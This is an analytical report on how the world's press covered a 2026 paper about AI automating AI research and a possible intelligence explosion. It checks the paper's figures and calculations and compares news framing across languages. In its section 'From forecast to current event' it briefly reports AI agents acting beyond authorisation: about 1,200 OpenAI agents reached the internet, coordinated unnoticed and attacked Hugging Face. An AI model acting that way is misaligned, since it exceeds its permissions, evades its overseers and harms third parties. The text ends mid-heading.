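# How the world's press reported the Hinton–Bengio paper on an intelligence explosion, September and October 2026

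## The paper and what it claims

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in the mid-1960s that a machine cleverer than people could design better machines, and that human intelligence would then fall far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord spells out what Good left implicit, that the design step repeats: a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and observers disagree about whether it has begun. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two camps. Some observers see the early stages of recursive self-improvement in the way researchers now use AI, while others think this use is closer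 to the arrival of the spreadsheet.

On 28 September 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, at the University of Cambridge, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by 22 authors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are on track to do most of the work of AI research and development (R&D) within a few years, and possibly all of it. They argue that this could set off an intelligence explosion and that governments should prepare for one now. They hedge nearly all of these claims and call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They also name four things that could slow or stop the process: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that simply take time.

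### The authors and their employers

The best-known authors are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and the press calls all three the godfathers of AI because of that work. LeCun is not an author. Andrew Barto, another of the paper's authors, shared a later Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. The authors also include company scientists, an economist, a moral philosopher and several policy researchers.

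| Affiliation printed on the paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark; Anton Korinek (also University of Virginia) |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| University of Cambridge, Programme on AI Science and Policy | Christoph Winter (also Institute for Law & AI); Sören Mindermann |
| University of Oxford | Hilary Greaves; Ben Bariach; Philip Torr |
| University of Toronto and Vector Institute | Geoffrey Hinton; Sheila McIlraith |
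| Mila, Université de Montréal and LawZero | Yoshua Bengio |
| University of British Columbia and Vector Institute | Jeff Clune |
| University of California, Berkeley | Dawn Song |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst | Andrew Barto |
| University College London | Thore Graepel |
| GovAI | Alan Chan; Sam Manning (also Foundation for American Innovation) |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Samuel Hammond |
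| Forethought | Tom Davidson |
| AI Policy Institute | Daniel Eth |
| Guidelight | Girish Sastry |

Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Song is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, a report for the technology site The Next Web.

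These job titles are a good part of why the paper made news. Stan reported that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the warning came from people who hold senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, not from the companies.

Some of the paper's authors also have ties to the evidence it cites. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic publication behind one of the paper's main figures, and Korinek gave feedback on it. Davidson and Korinek co-authored the economic model that the paper cites on tasks that resist automation. These ties don't make the evidence wrong, but a number attributed to Anthropic in the paper does not always come from a source independent of the people citing it.

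### From research tool to research workforce

The argument has three steps. AI takes over research tasks, copies of it form a workforce far larger than any company could hire, and that workforce builds better AI.

Chan and colleagues' account of the beginning of the process relies mostly on two figures from Anthropic. One is that AI systems' share of the code the company approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic publication that Clark co-wrote, and the paper reports it correctly. Anthropic dates the low starting share to before February 2025, when it released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code, and describes the 80% as the share of lines merged into its codebase that its own model, Claude, wrote.

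Lines of code are a crude measure, though. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Knowing who wrote the code also doesn't establish who decided what to build. Anthropic says Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

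The other figure is the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of metrics released in September. 杨宸 (Yang Chen) explained the figure in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic graded its work on a scale modelled on one from the research group Epoch AI. The 26% is work graded "AI leads", where a person gives broad instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the job. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the grade below, "AI collaborates", and none had reached full autonomy.

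Chan and colleagues write that AI "autonomously completed" this work. "Autonomously" is a little stronger than the scale supports, although they immediately add the qualification about supervision. The paper also gives a slightly different starting date from Yang's, with the share at 1% in March rather than under 1% in February, but the rise is so steep that this hardly matters.

Other evidence comes from tests of AI systems. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues note that the length of task AI can handle has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI will be able to do research projects of several months by mid-2028, though they call this a tentative extrapolation. The extrapolation doesn't depend much on the exact doubling time. Anthropic puts the doubling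 time at roughly four months and cites a model from spring 2026 that could work for at least 16 hours. At that rate, six doublings would bring the figure to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by spring 2028.

The paper also says that AI systems sometimes beat human experts at research. In one of the experiments behind this claim, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

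In the other experiment, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude what it would have done next. The company's best model made the better choice 64% of the time. On 127 different moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Chan and colleagues write that AI predicts useful next steps better than experts "in some situations", an important qualification because Claude usually did better only when the researcher had gone wrong.

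A company with one AI system as good as an expert researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that number in their supplement. AI models produce text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. The main text uses the cautious end, "at least millions of top human researchers", whereas today's leading companies employ thousands.

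This estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts everything OpenAI can generate in a day, which would leave nothing for the company's customers. A tenth of the lowest figure would still be 200,000 researchers.

In the last step, the enlarged workforce finds ways to make AI more capable or cheaper to run, and either improvement enlarges the workforce again. Chip design has long had similar feedback, because better chips run the software that engineers use to design better chips. According to Chan and colleagues, AI may differ in how much of the work of making its successor it does itself. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas better hardware has to wait for factories. They estimate that at full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply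 the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow by that factor.

The authors do not think the loop has started to sustain itself. They write that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close to it. If the loop does become self-sustaining, they expect benefits such as medical cures to arrive years or decades early. They also expect three groups of dangers: technology that outruns society's ability to adapt, loss of human control over AI, and the erosion of checks on power.

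### Where the five weeks come from

The paper's most quotable claim is that a year's worth of AI progress could come to take about five weeks. That figure comes from a short calculation, and it depends almost entirely on one quantity, the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*.

*r* is the number of times a technology doubles in quality for each doubling of the research labour that goes into it. More researchers find more improvements, but the easy ones go first, and people get in each other's way. In an ordinary field, *r* describes how much labour progress takes. In a fully automated loop, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research labour, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and peters out if it is below 1.

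In symbols, Chan and colleagues let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for effective research labour, and assume that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional researchers contribute, and β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Their ratio, λ/β, is *r*. The model represents full automation by assuming that *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1.

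The values come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 piece for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using historical data from three subfields of AI research, they found central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9, with wide margins of error that extend below 1 in two subfields. Chan and colleagues average across the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39.

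The rest is arithmetic:

1. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
2. For growth to become ten times as fast, quality has to double about 8.5 times. The authors round this up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements now halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.
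4. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. The ninth takes two weeks. All nine together come to 17 months, which the authors give as "about 1.5 years".
5. At ten times today's pace, 52 weeks of progress take 5.2 weeks.

Recalculation confirms all of these numbers, but they are easy to misread. The year and a half begins on the day AI research becomes fully automated, so it is not a forecast for early 2028. "A year's worth of progress" means a year at today's pace. In the same sentence, the authors make the claim conditional on *r* staying where it is and no other bottleneck appearing. Their equation leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

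The calculation is cautious in that it starts the automated loop at today's speed, as if several million new researchers made no difference on the first day. But it is also fragile, because if the doublings keep shortening by the same proportion after the ninth, infinitely many more fit into less than two further months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this type give infinite progress in finite time, and that real constraints rule this out because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can only run so fast. The tenfold speed-up comes at month 17, and the formula breaks down before month 19. The five weeks are best read as an illustration of what *r* = 1.39 would mean if no constraints slowed progress. Treating them as a prediction would require much better evidence about *r* than anyone has, and Ho and Whitfill themselves say that the debate rests on shakier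 data than most people realise.

### What the authors ask of governments

The recommendations fall into three groups. The authors address them to policymakers, "including at the highest levels of government leadership", and present most of them as options they "should consider".

**Visibility into automation.** Companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, so an intelligence explosion could begin without anyone outside noticing. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors how much of the research AI is doing, how fast AI is progressing and what incidents have occurred inside the company. They would also consider independent evaluations before systems are deployed internally, and auditors who work inside the company. American nuclear and bank regulators already work in a similar way.

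A review at Anthropic a few weeks later shows some of the limits of voluntary access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The public can read that conclusion but can't check much of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

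The **steering and constraining** group is the largest and most contentious. It includes safety requirements that a company would have to meet before continuing development, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and closer oversight of the data centres where automated research runs, with ways to pause particular jobs. Some research would have to run on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also fund safety research and useful applications where the market neglects them.

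The authors propose that countries share information about incidents, negotiate agreements to pace progress, develop the tools to verify those agreements, and run war games. They want states to make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. They also warn that their own proposals, if badly designed, could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. They include several ways to pause AI research but do not call for stopping it now.

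**Preparing society.** Since laws and institutions take years to build, Chan and colleagues want work on them to start before anyone knows whether they will be needed. They propose emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability or a loss of control, and safeguards to keep a government's own use of AI within the law. They also want citizens and civil society to have AI tools good enough to detect and contest abuses, and public money to fund medical countermeasures against biological attacks.

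Reporters could also work from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of about a page. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan and Manning work, published it on the same day as the paper. The summary follows the paper closely, but some of its language is blunter because it is so short. The paper's limits on capability growth within a given period become "a speed limit on capabilities growth", and options to pause specific workloads become an option to shut experiments down. If a news report uses firmer wording than the paper, that wording may therefore come from GovAI rather than the journalist.

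### How to compare the news reports

A paper of this length contains far more than a news article can cover, so every report has to select from it. Media scholars study this selection as framing. Many still use the political communication researcher Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which framing means selecting some parts of a subject and making them stand out in a way that promotes a certain view of it. According to Entman, frames can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a single text need not do all four.

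In the paper's own frame, the problem is progress too fast for people to govern, and the cause is companies automating their own research while they compete with one another. The judgement is that "relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared", and the remedy is for governments to act in advance. A news report could get every fact right and still change this frame, for instance by making the machines the cause and leaving out the companies, or by describing the danger at length and dropping the remedies.

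Five features make the differences between reports visible.

- **The authority named.** Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, a report for the American news site Axios, names only Hinton and brings in three of the others by job title alone: OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. A report that leads with the godfathers of AI, or with the University of Cambridge, gives readers a different reason to believe the warning.
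- **The figure stressed.** The five weeks are a conditional projection, the millions of researchers are an estimate, and the 80% and 26% are one company's measurements. They differ a good deal in how much weight they can bear.
- **The risks listed.** This is where Entman's problem definition shows most clearly, and where material from other warnings most easily gets in.
- **The remedies listed.** Without them the paper turns into a prophecy. With them it is a policy proposal that a reader can agree or disagree with.
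- **The doubts kept.** The authors' "could" can become "will" in a headline or in translation, and the conditions on the five-week figure take up space that a short article may not have.

This list has no separate line for judgement, the third of Entman's functions, because journalists seldom state one outright. It tends to show in which authorities they cite and how they handle doubt.

The articles compared on these five points came from web searches in several languages, so they are not a random sample of the world's coverage. Such searches favour outlets that search engines index well and that can be read without a subscription. The articles can show that a particular change to the paper's message happened, and sometimes how, but not how common it was. One outlet's report is also weak evidence about the rest of its country's press.

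## The first English-language reports

The earliest report with a known publication time is Olson's. Axios published it five seconds after 15:00 UTC on 28 September, so the site had probably written the story in advance and waited for an agreed release time. If so, other newsrooms had the paper early too. The Guardian's story was out by 19:38 UTC, when Enikos' *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) retold it for a Greek news site. Stan followed on The Next Web at 20:45 and cited The Wall Street Journal, which must have published by then. Bloomberg ran a story the same day. Other English-language outlets may well have covered the paper too, but these five presented it in quite different ways.

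This report relies on Enikos's retelling of the Guardian's story. For Bloomberg's, it relies on 凤凰网's *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) that the news portal iFeng carried the next morning. Other sources repeat less of the Journal's story. Stan links to it and took one detail from it, and 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, an article for the Korean site iNews24, repeats something that Dawn Song told the Journal. Retellings like these are good evidence of what was in the original stories, but details they omit may still have been there.

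### Who gives the warning

Axios ran its article under the headline "AI pioneers warn of an 'intelligence explosion'". In the first sentence, Olson attributes the warning to leading researchers and policy figures, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who think AI could progress much faster as it takes over more of its own development. Olson names these companies before any individual. Further down, he devotes a paragraph to Hinton, whose participation he calls noteworthy because so many people credit Hinton with the ideas behind today's boom.

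The Guardian's first sentence was probably very close to the opening of the Enikos article, in which two of the "godfathers" of modern AI, together with senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn governments to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. The next morning, Jucan (2026) opened *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, an article for the Romanian site HotNews, with almost the same sentence. Two journalists writing in different languages are unlikely to have arrived at it independently.

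On 10 September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) already used "Godfather of AI" to caption a photograph of Hinton. Its headline called him and a colleague "pioneers", the word Axios chose for the paper's authors. Readers who have never heard of neural networks can see from "godfathers" why these two men matter. The label also bases the warning's authority on two authors who don't work for a company that sells AI, whereas Axios's first sentence bases it on insiders, who know more about what is going on inside the companies but also have more to gain or lose from regulation.

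The Journal seems to have led with the demand for oversight. The web address of its article, which appears in Stan's link, contains the words "top AI researchers call for urgent oversight of self-improving systems", presumably an early form of the headline. A reader who saw only the headlines would have learned of a policy proposal for governments from the Journal and of a possible danger to everyone from Axios, which used the word "explosion". Chan and colleagues make both points, so neither headline distorts the paper.

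According to 凤凰网's retelling, Bloomberg led with executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft jointly urging policymakers to watch how far AI systems had got in improving themselves. Of these reports, this one matches the author list least well. Only four of the 22 authors list one of those companies as an employer on the paper, and a fifth, Song, is connected to Meta only through her other job. Stan noted that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a joint appeal by executives.

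Neither Olson nor 凤凰网 mentions Alan Chan or Christoph Winter, the paper's first two authors. The Next Web and Enikos illustrated the story with a portrait of Hinton. Axios used an animation of a computer screen with a glitching warning sign.

### What the reports kept of the argument

| Report | Who warns, in the opening sentence | Figures | Dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, by Olson | AI researchers and policy leaders, including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | A year's advances in weeks; a workforce equal to millions of top researchers | Too little time for governments to respond; from Hinton's earlier warnings, job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons |
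| The Next Web, by Stan | More than 20 AI researchers | Years of progress in months; 80% of code; 26% of R&D work; months-long projects by mid-2028; millions of top researchers | AI outrunning society; loss of control, at the extreme with human extinction; weaker checks on power |
| The Guardian, as retold by Enikos | Two "godfathers" of AI, with executives of OpenAI and Anthropic | Years of progress in months; millions of top researchers | Loss of control; weaker checks on power; biological and cyber threats; geopolitical instability |
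| Bloomberg, as retold by 凤凰网 | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft | None | Progress faster than society can steer or adapt to; weaker human oversight |

Olson used the paper's most fragile figure, the five weeks, but softened it in the Axios report to "a matter of weeks" and only "in one scenario". The report omits the conditions behind the calculation, though readers can tell that this isn't the paper's main forecast. Stan and Enikos opened with years of progress in months, which is the definition of an intelligence explosion. This sounds nearly as dramatic and doesn't depend on any particular value of *r*.

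Olson, Stan and Enikos all accurately report the estimate of millions of researchers, including the condition that AI must first reach expert level in AI research.

Stan gives the most numbers. It says that AI did 26% of Anthropic's R&D work "with only light human supervision", which is closer to what Anthropic measured than the paper's "autonomously completed". Stan also says that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, but the numbers that follow come from Anthropic alone.

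Olson's verbs are less consistent than the figures. The first sentence of the Axios report uses "could", but a few lines later Olson has the authors saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. The authors don't say that, and under the heading "Reality check" Olson reports that they consider one far from certain. A reader who stopped before that heading would have thought they were predicting one. Olson also defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly, although in the paper's own model the loop peters out if *r* is below 1.

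Of the paper's dangers, Olson mainly reports the first, progress that outruns governments and institutions. The article names specific threats only in a sentence about what Hinton has discussed since he left Google. These overlap a good deal with the dangers in the paper, so readers get roughly the right idea but attribute it to the wrong source. The article omits the erosion of checks on power, in which a company, a government or one branch of a government uses a lead in AI to escape the limits on it. That omission matters because this is the danger in which people do the harm. Enikos quotes the authors on it at length, and Stan lists it too.

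The short news reports covered the proposed remedies better than one might expect. Olson lists mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators, safety requirements and ways to pause certain work. 凤凰网 lists closer supervision of the data centres that run automated research, and emergency plans for different scenarios. But Olson's Axios report narrows one of the proposals. It describes safety requirements "for testing powerful systems", whereas Chan and colleagues want requirements for continuing to develop and deploy them, which would give regulators much more power.

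Both articles also leave out the international proposals, including agreements to pace progress and the tools to verify them. Without these, the programme looks like ordinary domestic regulation. Neither article indicates that the authors had considered why any country would restrain its own companies while a rival carried on.

### "The window for action may close"

Four of the reports quote the same sentence from the paper: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Olson and 凤凰网 end with it, while Stan puts it near the top. Enikos places it directly after a much longer quotation and introduces it as a clear warning. By 00:50 UTC on 29 September, less than ten hours after Axios published, the sentence had appeared in English, Greek and Chinese.

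The window also appeared in headlines. Axios and The Next Web used fairly plain headings on their pages, but both mentioned the window in the headline shown when somebody shares the link. Enikos put it in the main headline. Editors evidently thought it would make people click.

Several reporters probably read the paper, or press material about it, and picked out the same sentence about the window, though the later outlets may have copied it from Axios. Judging by the retellings, the Guardian and Bloomberg surrounded the sentence with different material from the paper. Enikos has the passage on checks on power, while 凤凰网 has the authors' judgement that the world isn't sufficiently prepared. GovAI's one-page summary doesn't contain the sentence, so whoever first quoted it had gone beyond the summary.

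The line is easy to quote because it has only eleven words, no number and no technical term except the one already in the headline. The longer quotation in Enikos has more than forty words in Greek. The metaphor needs no adapting, since Greek and Chinese both use a window for a limited opportunity. The line also gives editors a reason to print the story now, and reporters can end on it as a call to act without explaining what the action would be.

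The word "may" carried over into Greek as *μπορεί* and into Chinese as 可能, so a newsroom could run an alarming line and still quote the authors accurately. But "may" applies only to the closing of the window and leaves open how likely an intelligence explosion is. The sentence's only indication of that likelihood is "once", which people normally use for things they expect to happen. "If" would have fit the rest of the paper better.

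The shortened versions changed the condition as well. In its headline for sharing, The Next Web wrote that the window may close and mentioned the explosion only afterwards, as the subject of the warning. Axios wrote that the window may close "if AI begins improving itself", which is a much earlier trigger. Chan and colleagues tie the closing window to the start of an explosion, which they don't think has begun. AI has been helping to improve AI for some time, as the paper's figures on code show, so under the Axios wording the window could already be closing.

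### What readers had heard in the weeks before

The press was already covering the subject when the paper appeared. About seven weeks earlier, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* had used the phrase "intelligence explosion" and suggested that this might be the most consequential technological transition in human history. Chan and colleagues would use nearly the same superlative. In the Axios article, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both declared that the singularity, the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development, had arrived. That article had a "Reality check" too, about how slowly companies and governments would absorb the technology, so the heading is a regular feature at Axios. Coverage of the September paper was therefore certain to include some space for doubt, whatever Olson thought of the forecast.

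On 30 July, *More than 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026), a story by the German news agency dpa in Malaysia's The Star, described an open letter from 1,171 researchers and executives at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The signatories wanted the US government to join international efforts to govern the pace of AI development. The letter followed an incident with an OpenAI model that many in the industry took as a warning.

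Jakub Pachocki, one of the paper's authors, published an essay on 6 September, three weeks before the paper appeared. 杨 (Yang) reported in *AI面临失控？* that Pachocki expected AI would soon be able to improve itself without human involvement, and that he hoped companies would make it normal to slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards. On 9 September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. It also reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was leaving.

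On 12 September NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had joined the calls for a slowdown, and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. Commentators then discussed whether the calls would have any effect. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, an analysis for the entertainment trade site TheWrap, wrote that the big labs rarely agree on something so critical, but that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Martin wrote that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* for Fox Business, reported critics' worries about innovation and competition with China.

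An editor who received the paper in late September therefore recognized its subject easily. Axios had published an explainer on recursive self-improvement on 22 September, and Olson links to it. Because the subject was familiar, the authors' jobs were also a more awkward credential than they would have been in the spring. On the morning of 28 September, hours before the paper came out, ABC News ran a wire story, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which asked what the companies stood to gain from warning people about their own products. Olson doesn't raise that question, and she quotes nobody outside the author list.

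### From forecast to current event

The reporters set the paper's conditional claim about the future beside things that had already happened.

Under the heading "Catch up quick", Olson writes that the warning comes after Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their most advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, but Olson thinks they raise questions about how far the companies can control their technology. The next line returns to the paper and its authors' view that society is unprepared, which makes the incidents look like the first signs of the explosion.

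The incidents are evidence about whether people can keep AI systems under control, which is one of the paper's concerns, but not about whether automated research would speed up or peter out. A company could have thousands of misbehaving agents and an *r* well below 1. Axios had made the same pairing in its earlier article, which moved from breakthroughs in automated research to "unsettling signs of autonomous behavior", so coverage of the paper seems to have followed an existing frame.

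Stan's example is easier to justify, because Chan and colleagues cite it themselves. In what Stan calls the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. According to 杨, the models had coordinated unnoticed through message boards to attack Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. Stan then moves from what might happen to what a company has already done, adding that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models. The pause may not have been new, since Wallstreetcn ran a headline on 19 August about a continuing pause in frontier training at OpenAI.

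Some of the present tense in the coverage came from the authors themselves. In the remark that 정 repeats, Song told the Journal that overseeing AI agents already required another AI, because human abilities were no longer enough. Song was describing 2026, while the paper Song signed is mostly about later years.

There is a good case for reporting the paper alongside the incidents. Chan and colleagues base their argument on this year's measurements, and they suspect that the newest systems are close to the point where the loop would sustain itself. Treating the whole paper as speculation would have represented it less accurately. But readers needed some help to see that "AI agents are misbehaving now" and "AI progress will soon speed up tenfold" are separate claims, and that the evidence for the first is far better. Olson's "Reality check" gives some of that help, but it comes after the incidents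 and casts doubt only on the explosion, so it never quite separates the two claims.

The September calls created a different risk, that readers would take the paper for another demand to slow down. Pachocki had gone further in his own essay than he and his co-authors do in the paper. There they ask governments to build the means of slowing AI research, but don't ask anyone to use them yet. Olson preserves this difference by writing that the researchers want ways to pause or slow the acceleration "if needed".

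Others wanted more that day, including Brakel (2026), whose statement for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, *We must pressure AI companies*, called for pressure on the companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. It appeared at 13:39 UTC, less than an hour and a half before Axios published, and responded to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by heads of state. Chan and colleagues had written their recommendations for readers at that level, but Olson's article does not mention the heads of state.

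## Greek, Romanian, Hungarian, Swiss, Russian and Israeli reports

The universities on the paper's author list are all British, Canadian or American, so an editor in Athens or Bucharest had no local author to call. It was quicker to take the story from an English-language newsroom that had already reported it. Enikos did this in Greece within an evening, and Jucan almost certainly did it for HotNews in Romania the next morning. By comparison, the Ukrainian news site Vlasti (2026), in *Коли ШІ почне покращувати себе сам*, worked from Axios rather than the Guardian.

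| Report | Published (UTC) | Headline in English | Source followed | Who warns, in the opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enikos, Greece | 28 September, 19:38 | "Godfathers" of AI warn of uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" – "The window for action may close" | The Guardian, credited | Two "godfathers" of AI, with top executives of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Vlasti, Ukraine | 29 September, about 07:00 | When AI begins to improve itself, humanity will have almost no time to react – OpenAI and Anthropic | Axios, credited | Leading researchers and executives, including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
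| Jucan, Romania | 29 September, 08:48 | The "godfathers of AI" are worried that the technology will undergo a dangerous "explosion" | The Guardian, judging by the opening sentence | Two researchers nicknamed the "godfathers" of AI, with senior executives of OpenAI and Anthropic |

The time given for the Ukrainian report is approximate because it comes from a timestamp on the report's picture. All three reports are second-hand, and other Greek and Romanian outlets may also have run the story.

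The reports differed considerably depending on their source. Greek reports used the Guardian's figure, that years of progress could fit into months, while Ukrainian reports used Axios's, that a year of progress could fit into a few weeks. Greek and Romanian reports also took the term "godfathers" from their sources, and Ukrainian reports took the company job titles from theirs.

### The Guardian's story in Greek

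Enikos published four hours and 38 minutes after Axios. The byline credits Katerina Chamaleli with *επιμέλεια*, or editing, a term Greek news sites often use for stories compiled from other sources. The Guardian's name comes at the end of the second paragraph. The portrait of Hinton probably came from the Guardian too, since the image file is named "guardian-1".

The quotations are the paper's own words translated into Greek, probably from the Guardian. The claim about the most important technological development in human history appears twice, first as a fragment and then inside the long passage on human control and checks on power. The Greek differs slightly between the two, as one would expect from somebody translating an English article paragraph by paragraph. The phrase probably didn't come from GovAI's one-page summary, because Chan and colleagues write "in history" there, without "human".

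One step of the argument seems to have changed in translation. In the paper, a company can put an improved model to work almost at once. In the Greek version, newer and stronger models *μπορούν να αναπτυχθούν πολύ γρήγορα* ("can be deployed very quickly"), but the verb can also mean "develop", and most readers of an article about building AI will take it that way. They would then think the authors assume from the start that new models are quick to build, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish.

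Enikos also defines recursive self-improvement as AI improving its own technology "without human intervention", which describes only the most advanced stage of the process. People still supervise the 26% of Anthropic's research work that the paper cites, for example. Two paragraphs later, the article says that AI systems already contribute to improving their own technology, so a careful reader can infer that the process has an earlier stage.

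### "Uncontrolled"

The biggest change is in the headline, where *Ανεξέλεγκτη* ("uncontrolled" or "uncontrollable") stands outside the quotation marks around "intelligence explosion". Readers can tell that the word isn't part of the authors' term, but probably not that it changes the term's meaning. The authors define an intelligence explosion by its speed and treat loss of control as one danger it might bring, whereas an uncontrolled explosion has already gone wrong. Greek reporters also use "controlled explosion" when police blow up a suspicious package, so "uncontrolled explosion" sounds even more like a disaster.

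It also makes the recommendations harder to understand. Much of the paper is about how governments could steer or slow an intelligence explosion, which would have little point if nobody could control one. The second half of the headline, about the window for action, partly makes up for this by implying that something can still be done.

The Greek wording becomes more careful further down the page. The headline doesn't use "could" for the explosion itself. The paragraph under it mentions the "possibility" of an explosion in which AI systems "will" dramatically speed up their own development. The article proper opens with the statement that governments should prepare for the possibility of an explosion in which the systems "could" do so. The future tense in the upper paragraph is defensible, since it describes what would happen if an explosion took place. Still, many people will have stopped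 reading before they reach the last and most accurate wording.

The word "possibility" is also missing from the box of key points between those two paragraphs. The first point is that godfathers and executives warn of an explosion in which AI systems will speed up their own development. The site notes under the box that Enikos journalists check the text of every summary. Software probably wrote the first draft, since the site would hardly need to announce these checks if its journalists wrote the summaries.

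The dangers listed in the box are biological and cyber threats, loss of human control and geopolitical instability. The box omits the erosion of checks on power, which takes up much of the longest quotation further down. Anyone who read only the box would have missed the authors' warning about what companies and governments might do with a lead in AI.

The upper paragraph also contains a smaller slip. The Greek puts a plural article before a singular "Nobel laureate" and then names both Hinton and Bengio, so a quick reader could take both men for laureates. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but Bengio has not won a Nobel. The article proper describes Hinton as the Nobel laureate and Bengio as a Canadian computer scientist.

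### An explosion of what?

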